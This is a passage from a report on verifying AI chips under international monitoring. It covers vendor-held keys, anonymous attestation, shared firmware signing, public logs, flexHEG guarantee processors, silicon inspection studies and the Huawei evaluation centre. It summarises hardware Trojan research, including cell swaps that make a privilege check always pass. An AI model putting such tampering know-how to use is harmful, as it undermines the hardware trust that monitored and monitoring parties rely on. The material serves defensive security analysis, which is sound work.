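| The root key that certifies chips | Certify a key held outside any chip, then sign false reports about the owner | Nothing, until someone accuses it |
| The key that signs firmware | Issue a version with a hidden function | An ordinary update |
| The list of expected values | Approve a rigged version, or reject a sound one | Nothing, or a sudden failure |
| The list of cancelled certificates | Cancel the certificates of honest chips | Failures with no change on its own side |
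| The service that checks reports | Store them and trace each chip's history | Nothing |

NVIDIA has all five powers over its own chips. According to Ansari, the H100's root of trust depends on keys fused into the chip when it is made. A buyer cannot confirm that nobody kept a copy of those keys.

A company that makes chips for its own use does not have this problem, because the maker it has to trust is itself. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) explains that each of Google's Titan security chips generates its own key material during manufacture, which lets Google recognise its machines. In *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026), a trade magazine article, Google employee Rajwade argues that trust in AI has to start in the hardware. A foreign ministry could accept this argument and conclude that it should not buy American hardware.

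An honest vendor may still have to obey its government. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode of a terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no court of appeal decided whether the government could compel a company to sign software. The monitored party has to plan for the possibility that a vendor loses such a case or receives a secret order.

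The monitoring party faces the same problem in reverse. If American inspectors had to check Huawei's chips in China, the reports would depend on keys held by a company that the Chinese government can instruct. Huawei could certify false chips or approve firmware that hides training runs.

The fifth power, tracing chips, is the easiest to use without being caught, because each certificate belongs to one chip. As with location checks, whoever collects the reports can follow one chip over time, and attestation also reveals its firmware version. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a report showing outdated firmware helps an attacker choose a target. Designers of personal computers faced the same problem more than 20 years ago.

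### How trusted computing dealt with identifying keys

In 1999 Intel announced that its Pentium III processors would carry a serial number that software could read. Privacy groups called for a boycott, and Intel switched the number off by default, then dropped it from later processors. Also in 1999, Intel and other companies formed the alliance that became the Trusted Computing Group. It designed the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and start-up measurements. The chip first reached computers in 2003.

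Critics objected that the TPM protected a computer against its owner as well as for them. Richard Stallman, the free-software activist, called the idea "treacherous computing". Critics also objected to the endorsement key, a permanent key unique to each TPM. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, warned that a computer's credentials could identify the machine and perhaps its user.

*Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes two alternatives to direct anonymous attestation. If every TPM held the same secret key, they would all look alike, but extracting the key from one TPM would let anyone pose as a TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's original solution was a "Privacy CA", a trusted body that knew every endorsement key. A TPM would create a fresh key for a transaction, and the Privacy CA would certify that the key came from a genuine TPM. But the Privacy CA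 had to be available for every transaction, and it could reveal which TPM was which if it shared its records.

Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen designed a replacement, direct anonymous attestation, which the Trusted Computing Group adopted in version 1.2 of the TPM. It lets a device prove that it belongs to a group, such as all genuine TPMs, without revealing which member it is. When the TPM joins, it chooses a secret number f, and an issuer checks once that the TPM is genuine and signs f without seeing it. From then on, the TPM proves that it knows a number the issuer has signed, without showing the number or the signature.

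The method builds on a protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr for proving knowledge of a secret x. Everyone knows a number g and the value y = gˣ, but in a large enough group nobody can work out x from y. The exchange has three messages:

1. The prover picks a random r and sends t = gʳ.
2. The verifier sends back a random challenge c.
3. The prover sends s = r − cx, and the verifier checks that t = gˢyᶜ.

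The check works because gˢyᶜ = gʳ⁻ᶜˣ · gᶜˣ = gʳ. Here is an example modulo 23 (keeping only the remainder after division by 23), which is far too small to be secure. Let g = 2 and x = 3, so y = 8. The prover picks r = 7, computes 2⁷ = 128, and sends the remainder, t = 13. The verifier sends c = 5. The powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so the prover's response s = r − cx = 7 − 15 = −8 becomes 3. The verifier computes 2³ × 8⁵, which also leaves 13, and accepts because this matches t.

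Somebody who doesn't know x can pass only by guessing c in advance, which is practically impossible if c is long. The verifier learns nothing about x, because it could have produced a similar-looking record on its own by choosing c and s first and calculating t from them. Direct anonymous attestation also hides y, which would identify the device as surely as a serial number.

With complete anonymity, someone who stole one f could pose as a thousand devices. The TPM therefore also sends N = ζᶠ, where ζ is an agreed number, and proves that it calculated N correctly. If an f becomes public, a verifier can calculate the matching N and reject any message that contains it. A device always produces the same N for the same ζ, but nobody can link the Ns it produces for different values of ζ.

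Designers of AI monitoring could make ζ depend on the monitoring party's name and the current month. The monitoring party could then count 8,000 different genuine chips in March and 8,000 in April without learning their serial numbers or whether the same chips were counted in both months. This would suit a treaty that limits the number of chips, but not export controls, where an inspector wants to know about one particular chip and a borrowed chip could stand in for a smuggled one.

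Camenisch points out that the software around the TPM can always break the method's anonymity by adding an identifier to each message, so the data centre's owner has to control that software. The group must also be large, because if the issuer created a separate group for each buyer, every proof would identify the buyer.

*Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2009) describes Intel's version of direct anonymous attestation, intended for devices including graphics chips. Intel said in 2016 that it had shipped more than 2.4 billion Enhanced Privacy ID keys, so the mathematics works at scale. An IETF draft fits the method into the current standard roles for attestation.

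### China's own module

Early TPMs used fixed algorithms, RSA for signatures and SHA-1 for hashes, but the Chinese government wanted computers in China to use cryptography it had approved. In 2007 its cryptography regulator published the specification for a national equivalent, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which used the Chinese algorithms SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption. Computer makers had to either fit the national module in computers for the Chinese market or ship them with the TPM left out or switched off.

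TPM 2.0, which became an international standard in 2015, ended the dependence on fixed algorithms. Each algorithm has an identifier, and a module can support whichever set its market requires, including the Chinese ones. Chinese companies now make TPM 2.0 chips themselves. A Chinese buyer can therefore have an internationally compatible module that uses Chinese algorithms and a Chinese manufacturer's keys.

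The compromise did not end all suspicion. In 2013 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security warned that using Windows 8 with a TPM 2.0 meant some loss of control over the operating system and the hardware. Its concern was who decides what a computer may run, which a choice of algorithms does not address.

AI chips are in a worse position than personal computers were, because a TPM is a cheap separate part that many companies can make, while an AI chip's root of trust is inside a product that few companies can make. Ansari also notes that when cryptography is built into a TEE's hardware, replacing an outdated algorithm means replacing the chip. A maker could avoid this by having new chips sign each report twice, once with an American-approved algorithm and once with a Chinese one. A forger without the keys would then have to break both. This would add little cost to a new design, but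 it would not stop the maker from misusing keys it holds.

### Sharing the power to sign firmware

Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip accept an update only if k of n named parties have signed it. An update can also change the list of signers, so a vendor could hand over its authority after delivery. The number of signatures required could depend on the type of change, with fewer needed to adjust a setting within a fixed range than to replace the whole system.

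Suppose an update needs signatures from k of n keys, and two rival blocs hold a keys each. Neither bloc can approve an update alone if k > a, and neither can block one alone if n − a ≥ k. Both conditions can hold only if n ≥ 2a + 1, so a neutral party must hold at least one key. With five keys, two for each bloc and one for a neutral body, the threshold should be three. The neutral body then has the deciding vote whenever the blocs disagree, and both will put pressure on it.

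Giving the monitored party sole authority to sign firmware would solve its trust problem, but that party could then sign firmware that reports false hashes, making the evidence unreliable. Requiring both parties' signatures protects both, but either could then hold up an urgent security fix. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for server chips started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, already offers something close to this, since it can be set to require the owner's signature on its firmware as well as the vendor's.

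A blocked update can do less harm if the system only produces evidence. Petrie and Aarne point out that updates can then be voluntary, since each report shows which version the chip is running. They also consider a basic version that no later update could take away. It would reassure the owner, but nobody could repair a flaw in it without the owner's help.

### Checking the reports at home

The monitored party doesn't have to send raw reports to the vendor or to a foreign agency. In Birkholz and colleagues' passport model, a device sends its evidence to a checking service and receives a signed result, which it can show to others. If the monitored party ran the service, the reports and serial numbers would stay inside the country and only the results would leave.

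The software for this largely exists. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) refers to Project Veraison, a set of open-source checking programs that began at the chip designer Arm and now belongs to an industry consortium. NVIDIA also offers a program that checks a GPU's report on the owner's machine, although it normally fetches the expected values and the list of cancelled certificates from NVIDIA. To check reports independently of NVIDIA, the monitored party would need its own copies of both. A draft format listed in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* allows distributors and device owners, not just the vendor, to supply the expected values.

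In *TrustMee* (2026), the vendor writes and signs the code that interprets its own chip's reports, and the service operator runs that code in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do. The signed result identifies the code, so the party relying on the result can decide whether to accept that version.

The owner could also certify its own chips. Birkholz and colleagues describe owners running their own endorser, a body that vouches only for the devices they own. If the monitoring party accepted only reports with both the vendor's certificate and the owner's, a vendor could no longer forge reports in the owner's name.

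The main disadvantage is that the monitoring party would receive its verdict from a service run by the party it is checking. It could send its own observers, or ask the service to attest to the software it runs. The second option brings back the original problem, because somebody has to make the hardware that the service runs on. The monitored party also has to pay for a team that understands the chips and learns of new flaws quickly.

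### Publishing every version

If the vendor publishes the hash of each firmware version, an owner can at least check that its chips run the same firmware as everyone else's. This check is useful because a vendor might treat customers differently, as Crypto AG did when it sold some of them weaker machines than others. But a hash only identifies the firmware. To find out what the firmware does, the owner needs the source code and a way to compile it that reproduces the hash exactly. Vendors treat such code as a trade secret. When neither party trusts the vendor's published hashes, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two jointly simulate a proper start-up inside a protected environment and record the resulting hashes, which keeps the code private.

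Publishing hashes doesn't rule out the vendor signing a secret version for one target. Petrie and Aarne observe that a signature easily proves that a party approved an update, but proving that it never approved one would need evidence from every device that holds its key. A public log avoids the need for that proof. The vendor adds the hash of every update to a list that it can extend but not edit, and the chip refuses any update without proof that it is on the list. The vendor then couldn't install a secret update without publishing its hash.

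If the log arranges its entries as a tree of hashes, a chip can confirm that one entry is among a million by checking a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A dishonest operator could still show one log to its target and another to everyone else. Independent witnesses, including the monitored party, should therefore sign each new state of the log, and the chip should require their signatures.

Apple uses a similar log for Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs AI requests from its customers' devices. Apple publishes the software's measurements in the log, and a device sends data only to servers that attest to running a listed version. Apple makes the servers, the devices and the log, so the system demonstrates the engineering well but is a weak model for two parties that distrust each other.

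The log takes few resources to run, but the code enforcing it must be in the chip before the parties start to rely on it, in a part that the vendor can't quietly replace. An honest vendor also loses some secrecy, because attackers can infer from an unexpected entry that older versions have a flaw.

### Two vendors for one function

The most expensive remedy avoids relying on any one maker. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a scheme in which two rival blocs each design and build a security processor to the same specification, and every AI chip carries both. The device accepts a result only if both processors produce it, so a backdoor in one is not enough to forge a result. A country outside both blocs can trust the device as long as it believes the blocs are not colluding.

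Aarne and Petrie give the example of security costs rising from 5% to 10% of a chip's price. On a $30,000 chip that is an extra $1,500, or $150 million for a cluster of 100,000 chips. Their proposal also requires a casing that both sides trust, to protect the part that compares the results, and they suggest nesting one bloc's casing inside the other's.

Petrie and Aarne's design locks the device when the two blocs' processors produce different results, so either bloc could disable chips by making its own processor disagree. The monitored party should ask for a design in which a disagreement cancels the report but leaves the chip running. Their alternative uses three processors from different makers and requires two to agree, which tolerates one faulty processor but needs a third supplier that both sides accept.

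Open designs make a second supplier more realistic. OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, went into production in 2025, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). The buyer would still have to check that the finished silicon matches the published design. Time is a bigger obstacle, as Petrie and Aarne estimate that security hardware built into AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of development to displace older chips at the frontier. A part added to existing chips would be quicker to deploy but easier to detach.

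If a mechanism is needed within a year or two, the realistic option is to combine a locally run checking service, the owner's own certificates and a public log. Shared signing should follow in the next generation of chips. A second security processor is worth its price only for a treaty between rivals, where neither side would accept the other's processor.

### How far anyone can trust the hardware today

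Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of trusted execution environments. By Intel's count, 55 flaws in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies became known in 2024.

Security specialists told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely hire leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and that a region of the chip used only for security would help. NVIDIA's GPUs use a processor that also has other duties, and the company had no programme to pay outsiders for finding flaws when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. However, Petrie and Aarne report that the security code on NVIDIA's built-in processors appears to be formally verified, meaning that mathematical proofs show it matches its specification.

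Ansari judged in April 2026 that attesting to AI work at the standard a treaty needs still requires research and development. He adds, citing earlier work, that TEEs on GPUs could not yet protect a job spread over several chips, while the largest training runs use thousands. NVIDIA has since announced that its Vera Rubin systems extend the protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* goes further and calls for accelerators to authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the servers around them.

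Chipmakers can fix some flaws with a firmware update, but usually not those in the silicon. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Governments should therefore expect known flaws to remain in chips they have already agreed to rely on.

A passing attestation report from a chip in a rival state's building is useful evidence but not proof. The rival can work on the chip in private for years, and one extracted key can sign reports for a chip that is doing something else. The monitoring party should combine attestation with evidence that does not depend on the chip, and should be able to revoke a key as soon as it leaks.

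The monitored party faces the risk of both forged reports and stolen secrets. Someone who extracts a key from one of its chips could sign a report of a violation that never happened, so no single report should be enough for an accusation. A broken TEE is most dangerous to the monitored party when that party's models are on a machine in someone else's building. If the test runs on the monitored party's own premises, behind its own gateway, even a completely broken TEE can send the monitoring party only the one message the gateway allows out.

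## Inspecting the design and the silicon

A signed report is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it, so a wary buyer will want evidence that the chip does what its documents say and nothing else. Ordinary testing can't provide that evidence, because a hidden function may do nothing until triggered. Tests also miss many accidental faults. According to the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), defective data-centre chips get past factory tests at least ten times as often as the industry's targets allow.

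A specialist quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* knew of no publicly documented case of a usable backdoor being planted in a chip. But chip companies rarely discuss such matters, and the specialist considered such a backdoor very possible given what researchers have done. In 2016 a team at the University of Michigan described an attack that needs as little as one extra logic gate, and a modern chip has billions of gates. The buyer is therefore searching for something that may well not be there, and needs to know how strongly a clean result indicates that the chip has no backdoor.

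### From specification to running chip

Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research company that needs trustworthy chips for its own systems, describes a chip's supply chain in *ZTEE*. Engineers write a specification and then source code that describes the circuits. Design software turns the code into a netlist, a list of gates and their connections, and then into a layout, a layered drawing of every shape on the chip. The factory makes masks from the layout and uses them as stencils to print each layer on silicon. Up to ten companies may then handle the chip during packaging, testing and delivery. Finally, the vendor loads firmware.

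Publishing the documents from one stage lets a buyer check that stage, but the buyer then has to connect it to the next one.

| Stage | What a buyer can check with full access | What the buyer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Whether the listed functions are acceptable | That the list is complete |
| Source code of the circuits | Whether the code does anything the specification leaves out | That the vendor built this version |
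| Layout | Whether it matches the source code | That the factory used this file |
| Masks | Whether they match the layout | That the factory used no others |
| Fabrication | Whether sample chips match the layout under a microscope | The chips nobody sampled, and changes the images don't show |
| Packaging and delivery | Whether the package contains only the expected parts | That nobody alters it afterwards |
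| Firmware | Whether the source code compiles to the file on the chip | That nobody signs a different version later |

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of hardware Trojans mostly in design and manufacturing. Buyers have little official help in dealing with it. In August 2026 the NSA published guidance on protecting custom chips, the first of three planned levels. According to Rambus, which sells chip designs, the guidance lists possible entry points from the first requirements to the user manual. But it mainly covers single pieces of silicon and leaves out firmware. An AI accelerator has stacks of memory chips in the same package as its processor, and its behaviour depends heavily on firmware.

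A microscope cannot show whether a chip's maker kept a copy of a key it wrote into the chip. Flashbots therefore rules out having the maker write the key and prefers a random number generator on the chip, connected to storage that nothing else can write to. The source code and layout would show whether any other circuit can reach that storage. If the chip creates its key only after the buyer switches it on, nobody who handled it earlier could have copied the key.

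### What open projects let a buyer check

The open-source root of trust OpenTitan began as a project of Google and the non-profit company lowRISC. Anyone can read the source code for its circuits, simulate it and test it for flaws. Some tools can also check the source code or netlist for circuits that would leak a key through their power use. Outsiders have far less information at the layout stage.

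The layout is secret mainly because of the factory's non-disclosure agreements. Customers must sign them to get the factory's process design kit, which contains the building blocks and rules for its production method, and the agreements also cover any layout made with the kit. When Flashbots wrote, the most advanced process with a public kit was a 130-nanometre one, about two decades behind the leading factories. The same chip made at 28 nanometres can cost a twentieth as much and be five to ten times better in speed or power use. A fully open chip is therefore possible today, but it would be slow and expensive.

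Official standards have added to the secrecy. Flashbots points out that Common Criteria, the scheme under which laboratories evaluate most secure hardware, credits developers for keeping a design confidential. Secrecy slows attackers, but it also prevents a suspicious buyer from inspecting the design.

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers build into server chips. A buyer can read its source code and firmware to see how it measures other firmware and signs reports. The public code doesn't show how a particular maker connected Caliptra to the rest of the chip, or what the closed parts around it can do. Those parts make up nearly all of the silicon.

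Flashbots suggests that factories unwilling to publish the layout and the kit give a small group of verifiers private access to them. The group would then state publicly that the layout matches the open netlist and that microscope images of a chip match the layout. If all the verifiers must agree, one honest member is enough to stop a false statement. But the factory would choose the members, so a monitored party should insist on naming at least one. The factory may refuse for fear of losing its production secrets.

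Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer, has tried to build hardware that users can inspect themselves. His handheld device Precursor, intended for keeping secrets, has a keyboard and a black-and-white screen simple enough to examine with a light or a microscope. Its main processor runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can configure after buying it. The owner compiles the processor from published source code and loads it onto the chip. A dishonest factory therefore can't know in advance where on the chip the sensitive circuits will be, which makes it much harder to tamper with them.

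An FPGA is slower and uses more power than a chip built for one job, so it could not replace an AI accelerator. It would suit a small monitoring device, such as one that signs a daily message. The buyer would still have to trust the FPGA's maker not to have hidden a backdoor that works no matter what design the buyer loads onto the chip.

### The flexHEG guarantee processor

The most ambitious plan for an open monitoring chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, whose shared signing scheme and log for counting operations came up earlier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole device. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work, which builds on an idea by co-author David "davidad" Dalrymple.

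Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could also read part of the AI chip's internal state. It could combine this information with signed messages from other enclosures to certify a general statement, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number.

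If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a sensor system would erase the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. Owners could also choose a version that permanently disables the AI chip. The sensor system would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

Petrie and colleagues conclude that such a device must be fully open source and auditable because it would stand in for an inspector trusted by all the major powers, and they doubt that one can be found. A guarantee processor would have access to model weights, training data and customers' queries, so a backdoor in it would be worse than one in almost any other component. Petrie and colleagues also want every party to be satisfied with the monitoring of the factories that make the processor and the enclosure. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to be less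 secure. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a dedicated, publicly backed and open research programme to build the device.

The main benefit for a suspicious buyer is having less to inspect. If data can leave the enclosure only through the guarantee processor, a small open chip, the large closed accelerator matters less. A Trojan in the accelerator could still spoil results, but it would have trouble sending data out. The two parties could have the guarantee processor made with an older process, which would make it easier to check under a microscope.

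That plan is hard to carry out because the links between AI chips in a cluster carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, and a processor that has to read and encrypt all that data can't be very small or very old. The designers may have to split the work between a fast modern chip that encrypts the data and a simple one that decides what gets out.

Firmware updates add to the inspection burden. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless it installs new firmware regularly, for instance every three months. At that rate, the monitored party would have to inspect four versions a year.

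### Looking for altered chips

An open design doesn't show that the chip a buyer receives matches it. To check, a laboratory has to open the chip, photograph its layers and compare the images with the layout. The best public test of this method is a 2023 study by researchers in Bochum, Germany, and Louvain, Belgium, with help from Germany's federal criminal police.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues used four chips that Moos had designed, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes. A "red team" introduced ten changes per chip, adding four logic cells and swapping six others. A cell is a ready-made group of transistors that performs one simple operation. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of 3.4 million cells, and a "blue team" had to find them.

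Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the red team altered the design files because nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip. The genuine chips then differed from the altered files in the same way that chips with Trojans would differ from genuine files.

The blue team ground and etched the silicon away from the back until the lowest layer was visible, then took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software lined up the pictures with the layout and checked every cell.

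| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Area examined | 2.1 mm² | 1.8 mm² | 1.1 mm² | 1.0 mm² |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. A person has to check each false alarm, but 360 among nearly 1.5 million cells is manageable. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms across all four chips, and the researchers expected a clean room and a better microscope to help. The study is good evidence that a laboratory can find additions and most swaps, but it provides no evidence about backdoors in the design itself, because the method assumes the layout is correct.

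Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, found all 40 of the 2023 changes by applying a new method to the same images. They compared the positions of vias, the small vertical connectors that show up as bright dots, and averaged 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise. But they also found that some cells with opposite functions have identical patterns of dots. In the 28-nanometre cell library, for example, some inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0, look the same as some buffers, which pass a 1 on unchanged. That library had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had only near matches.

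To show what an attacker could do with these pairs, Dorschel and colleagues worked on a layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses. Swapping three cells in the 65-nanometre version, or two in the 28-nanometre version, made the check on a program's privileges always succeed, so any program could read the processor's protected secrets. The swaps needed no new wiring. The team tested them only in simulation. Trying a forbidden operation would immediately reveal such a crude change, and a version with a secret trigger would need many more swaps.

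Designers can prevent this attack by testing a cell library for lookalikes once and leaving those cells out of any chip that needs high assurance, with little effect on the chip's size or speed. A monitored party could make this a condition of accepting a root of trust or a guarantee processor. Electron microscopy that reveals doping could also distinguish some lookalikes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be expensive to apply across a whole chip.

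The method would take far too long on a whole AI chip. The blue team needed 36 hours of microscope time for one square millimetre at 28 nanometres. An H100 is 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at that pace would take more than three years, even before accounting for the H100's much smaller transistors. Inspectors could instead examine only the security circuits, but they would then have to trust that nothing elsewhere on the chip can interfere with those circuits.

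Access to the true layout is as much of an obstacle as time. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) states that a full check compares the torn-down chip with layouts whose origin can be verified. It proposes training image-recognition software on artificial images made from distorted designs, so that a company could share the software with an outside laboratory without revealing its designs. The software would help the laboratory recognise the chip's features, but the laboratory would still need a genuine layout to compare them with. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) adds that stripping and photographing many chips of each type is hard for any single organisation, which is a reason for wary states to share a laboratory.

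Huang also developed a way to look inside a chip without destroying it, called Infra-Red In-Situ imaging (IRIS). It uses infrared light, which passes through silicon but not metal. A camera photographs the chip from behind and shows which areas contain transistors and which are empty, but not the wiring. IRIS would miss a small Trojan, but Flashbots calculates that a trigger that waits for one particular 64-bit number needs more than 100 gates, or over 400 transistors, which may be enough to show up. Designers could also include scan chains, which are test circuits that let an examiner set and read the chip's internal state.

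IRIS's great advantage is that a buyer can photograph every chip and still use it afterwards. Manufacturers usually mount AI chips face down, with the back of the silicon towards the cooler, which helps with photographing them. But IRIS uses infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,000 nanometres, so the gates of an advanced chip blur together. It also needs the back of the chip to be bare, which rules out some coatings that reveal tampering. Scan chains give attackers an extra way into the chip. X-ray methods produce far better images without damaging the chip, but the best of them needs a machine the size of a building.

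*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford team's study of attacks and countermeasures from design through manufacturing, likewise finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It proposes that neutral bodies do the checking and suggests ways to share factory data without exposing trade secrets. It also recommends combining several techniques and spending most on the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. In AI monitoring, priority would go to the root of trust, any guarantee processor and the chips in government clusters.

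### How many chips to destroy

Tearing down a chip destroys it, so a buyer can examine only a sample. Suppose someone has altered a fraction f of a large delivery, and a laboratory dismantles n chips chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 1% and n at 300, 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05, so the chance is about 95%. As a rule of thumb, a buyer who wants 95% certainty needs to sample about 3/f chips. The table applies this to a delivery of 100,000 chips.

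| Altered chips | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | Almost certain | 29 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 26% | About 2,950 |
| 10 (0.01%) | 3% | About 25,900 |
| 1 (0.001%) | 0.3% | 95,000 |

Sampling works well against a maker that rigs all or much of a production run, but hardly at all against an attacker who plants a few altered units in a chosen ministry or laboratory. To find those units, the buyer would have to destroy most of the delivery.

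The formula also assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it opens. If it misses half, as the blue team missed half the swapped cells at 28 nanometres, a sample of 300 gives only a 78% chance of exposing an alteration present in 1% of the chips, and the buyer needs to sample about 600 to get back to 95%.

At $30,000 each, 300 chips would cost $9 million, or 0.3% of the price of the delivery. Laboratory time is a tighter limit, since examining one square millimetre on each of the 300 chips at the 2023 pace would take 10,800 hours, or 45 days with ten microscopes running around the clock.

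Buyers can better protect themselves against targeted tampering by having chips assigned at random. In Flashbots's plan, a public lottery assigns some chips to inspectors and the rest to buyers, so a dishonest maker can't aim an altered chip at a particular customer. A government could do the same on its own territory by ordering all its chips together and drawing lots to decide which go to which site. If three chips in 100,000 are rigged and a sensitive site receives 1,000, the chance that it gets any of the three is about 3%. The draw should take place after delivery, because intelligence agencies have tampered with equipment in transit. Attackers could rig more chips, but inspecting a random sample would then be more likely to find them.

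An inspector who finds a Trojan in a chip will have difficulty proving it to anyone else. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of notes from a cryptography workshop, points out that a dismantled chip can no longer sign anything, so nobody can be sure which chip the pictures show. An inspector could invent a Trojan to discredit a manufacturer, or skip the work and report that the chip was fine. The notes suggest carrying out the analysis in public, like a vote recount, and secretly including chips with known alterations to catch inspectors who skip the work.

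A monitored party that only wants to decide whether to install a chip doesn't need outside witnesses, since it trusts its own laboratory. If it intends to accuse the vendor, it should invite the vendor and a neutral laboratory as witnesses before opening the first chip, and record each chip's identity while the chip still works.

### Source code and shipped software at the Huawei centre

Firmware is easier to compare than silicon because a laboratory can copy it exactly, but a well-funded inspection team has still failed at the comparison. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and examined the equipment Huawei sold to British telephone and broadband companies. From 2014 an oversight board led by a senior British cybersecurity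 official published a yearly report on the centre.

The staff could read Huawei's source code, but the networks ran binaries, the machine code that a compiler produces from it. To confirm that a binary came from that source code, someone has to compile the code again and get an identical file. The files often differ for innocent reasons. A compiler may insert the date or a folder name, and a different version of the compiler will translate the same code differently. Software makers have to remove these variations deliberately, and Huawei had not done so.

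In 2018 the oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the risk to national security. One reason was that the centre could not confirm that the source code it had studied was the code Huawei had used to build the software in British networks. In 2019 the board reported no material progress on the problems it had raised.

That year's report also described careless engineering. Software for one type of mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. British officials did not believe that Chinese state interference caused the defects. But a deliberate weakness can look just like a careless one, so an inspector who finds a hundred bugs can't rule out that somebody planted one of them.

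The centre gave Britain good evidence that no sales document would have supplied about the quality of Huawei's software, but it could not give lasting approval. In 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from many of the chips it used, and British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for equipment built with substitutes. The government ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

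A monitored party buying AI chips can avoid the worst of these problems by making the purchase conditional on the firmware matching its source code. Before paying, it would compile the source code in its own building with tools it had checked, then compare the result, apart from the vendor's signature, with the file on the chip. The vendor could protect its trade secrets by showing the source code only in a supervised room. Microsoft lets governments examine its source code at special centres, including one it opened in Beijing in 2016. NVIDIA could offer Chinese regulators something similar for the H20's successors.

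### Old processors and unexplained numbers

Another way to reassure a suspicious party is to use parts designed before anyone had a reason to rig them. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) describes an instrument for checking nuclear warheads that stores its secret data on punched cards and uses the 6502, a 1975 processor found in the Apple II and other early home computers. The 6502's designers could not have foreseen its use in warhead inspections, so they had no reason to hide a backdoor for that purpose. The chip also has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to see with an ordinary microscope, and hobbyists have reconstructed its entire circuit from photographs.

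Someone could still make a new, tampered copy of an old chip, so the parties would have to buy genuine old stock from sources that neither controlled, mix the chips and examine some of them. The 6502 is also far too slow to inspect a data centre's network traffic. It runs at about a million clock cycles per second, while a single fast link carries 50 billion bytes per second. The 6502 could do a small final job, such as checking that a daily message has the agreed length before a gateway releases it.

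People may also distrust a number in a public standard if nobody explains where it came from. Many secure systems, including Caliptra, sign messages using elliptic curves, which are a type of equation. NIST published its most widely used set of curves in 2000. The NSA had supplied a 20-byte "seed" for each curve, and a hash of the seed determined part of the equation. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so the NSA could not have picked a weak curve and then worked out a seed that produces it. But it could have tried a huge number of seeds until one gave a curve that only it knew how to break, and it never explained how it chose the seeds.

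Most specialists were not worried that the NSA had chosen the seeds to weaken the NIST elliptic curves, because a suitable weakness would have had to escape decades of outside study. Others pointed to Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted and that almost certainly contained an NSA backdoor. According to the best available account, Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who produced the seeds, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Jerry deserves a raise" and forgotten the exact words. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the missing phrases in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, which called the fears unfounded but worth clearing up.

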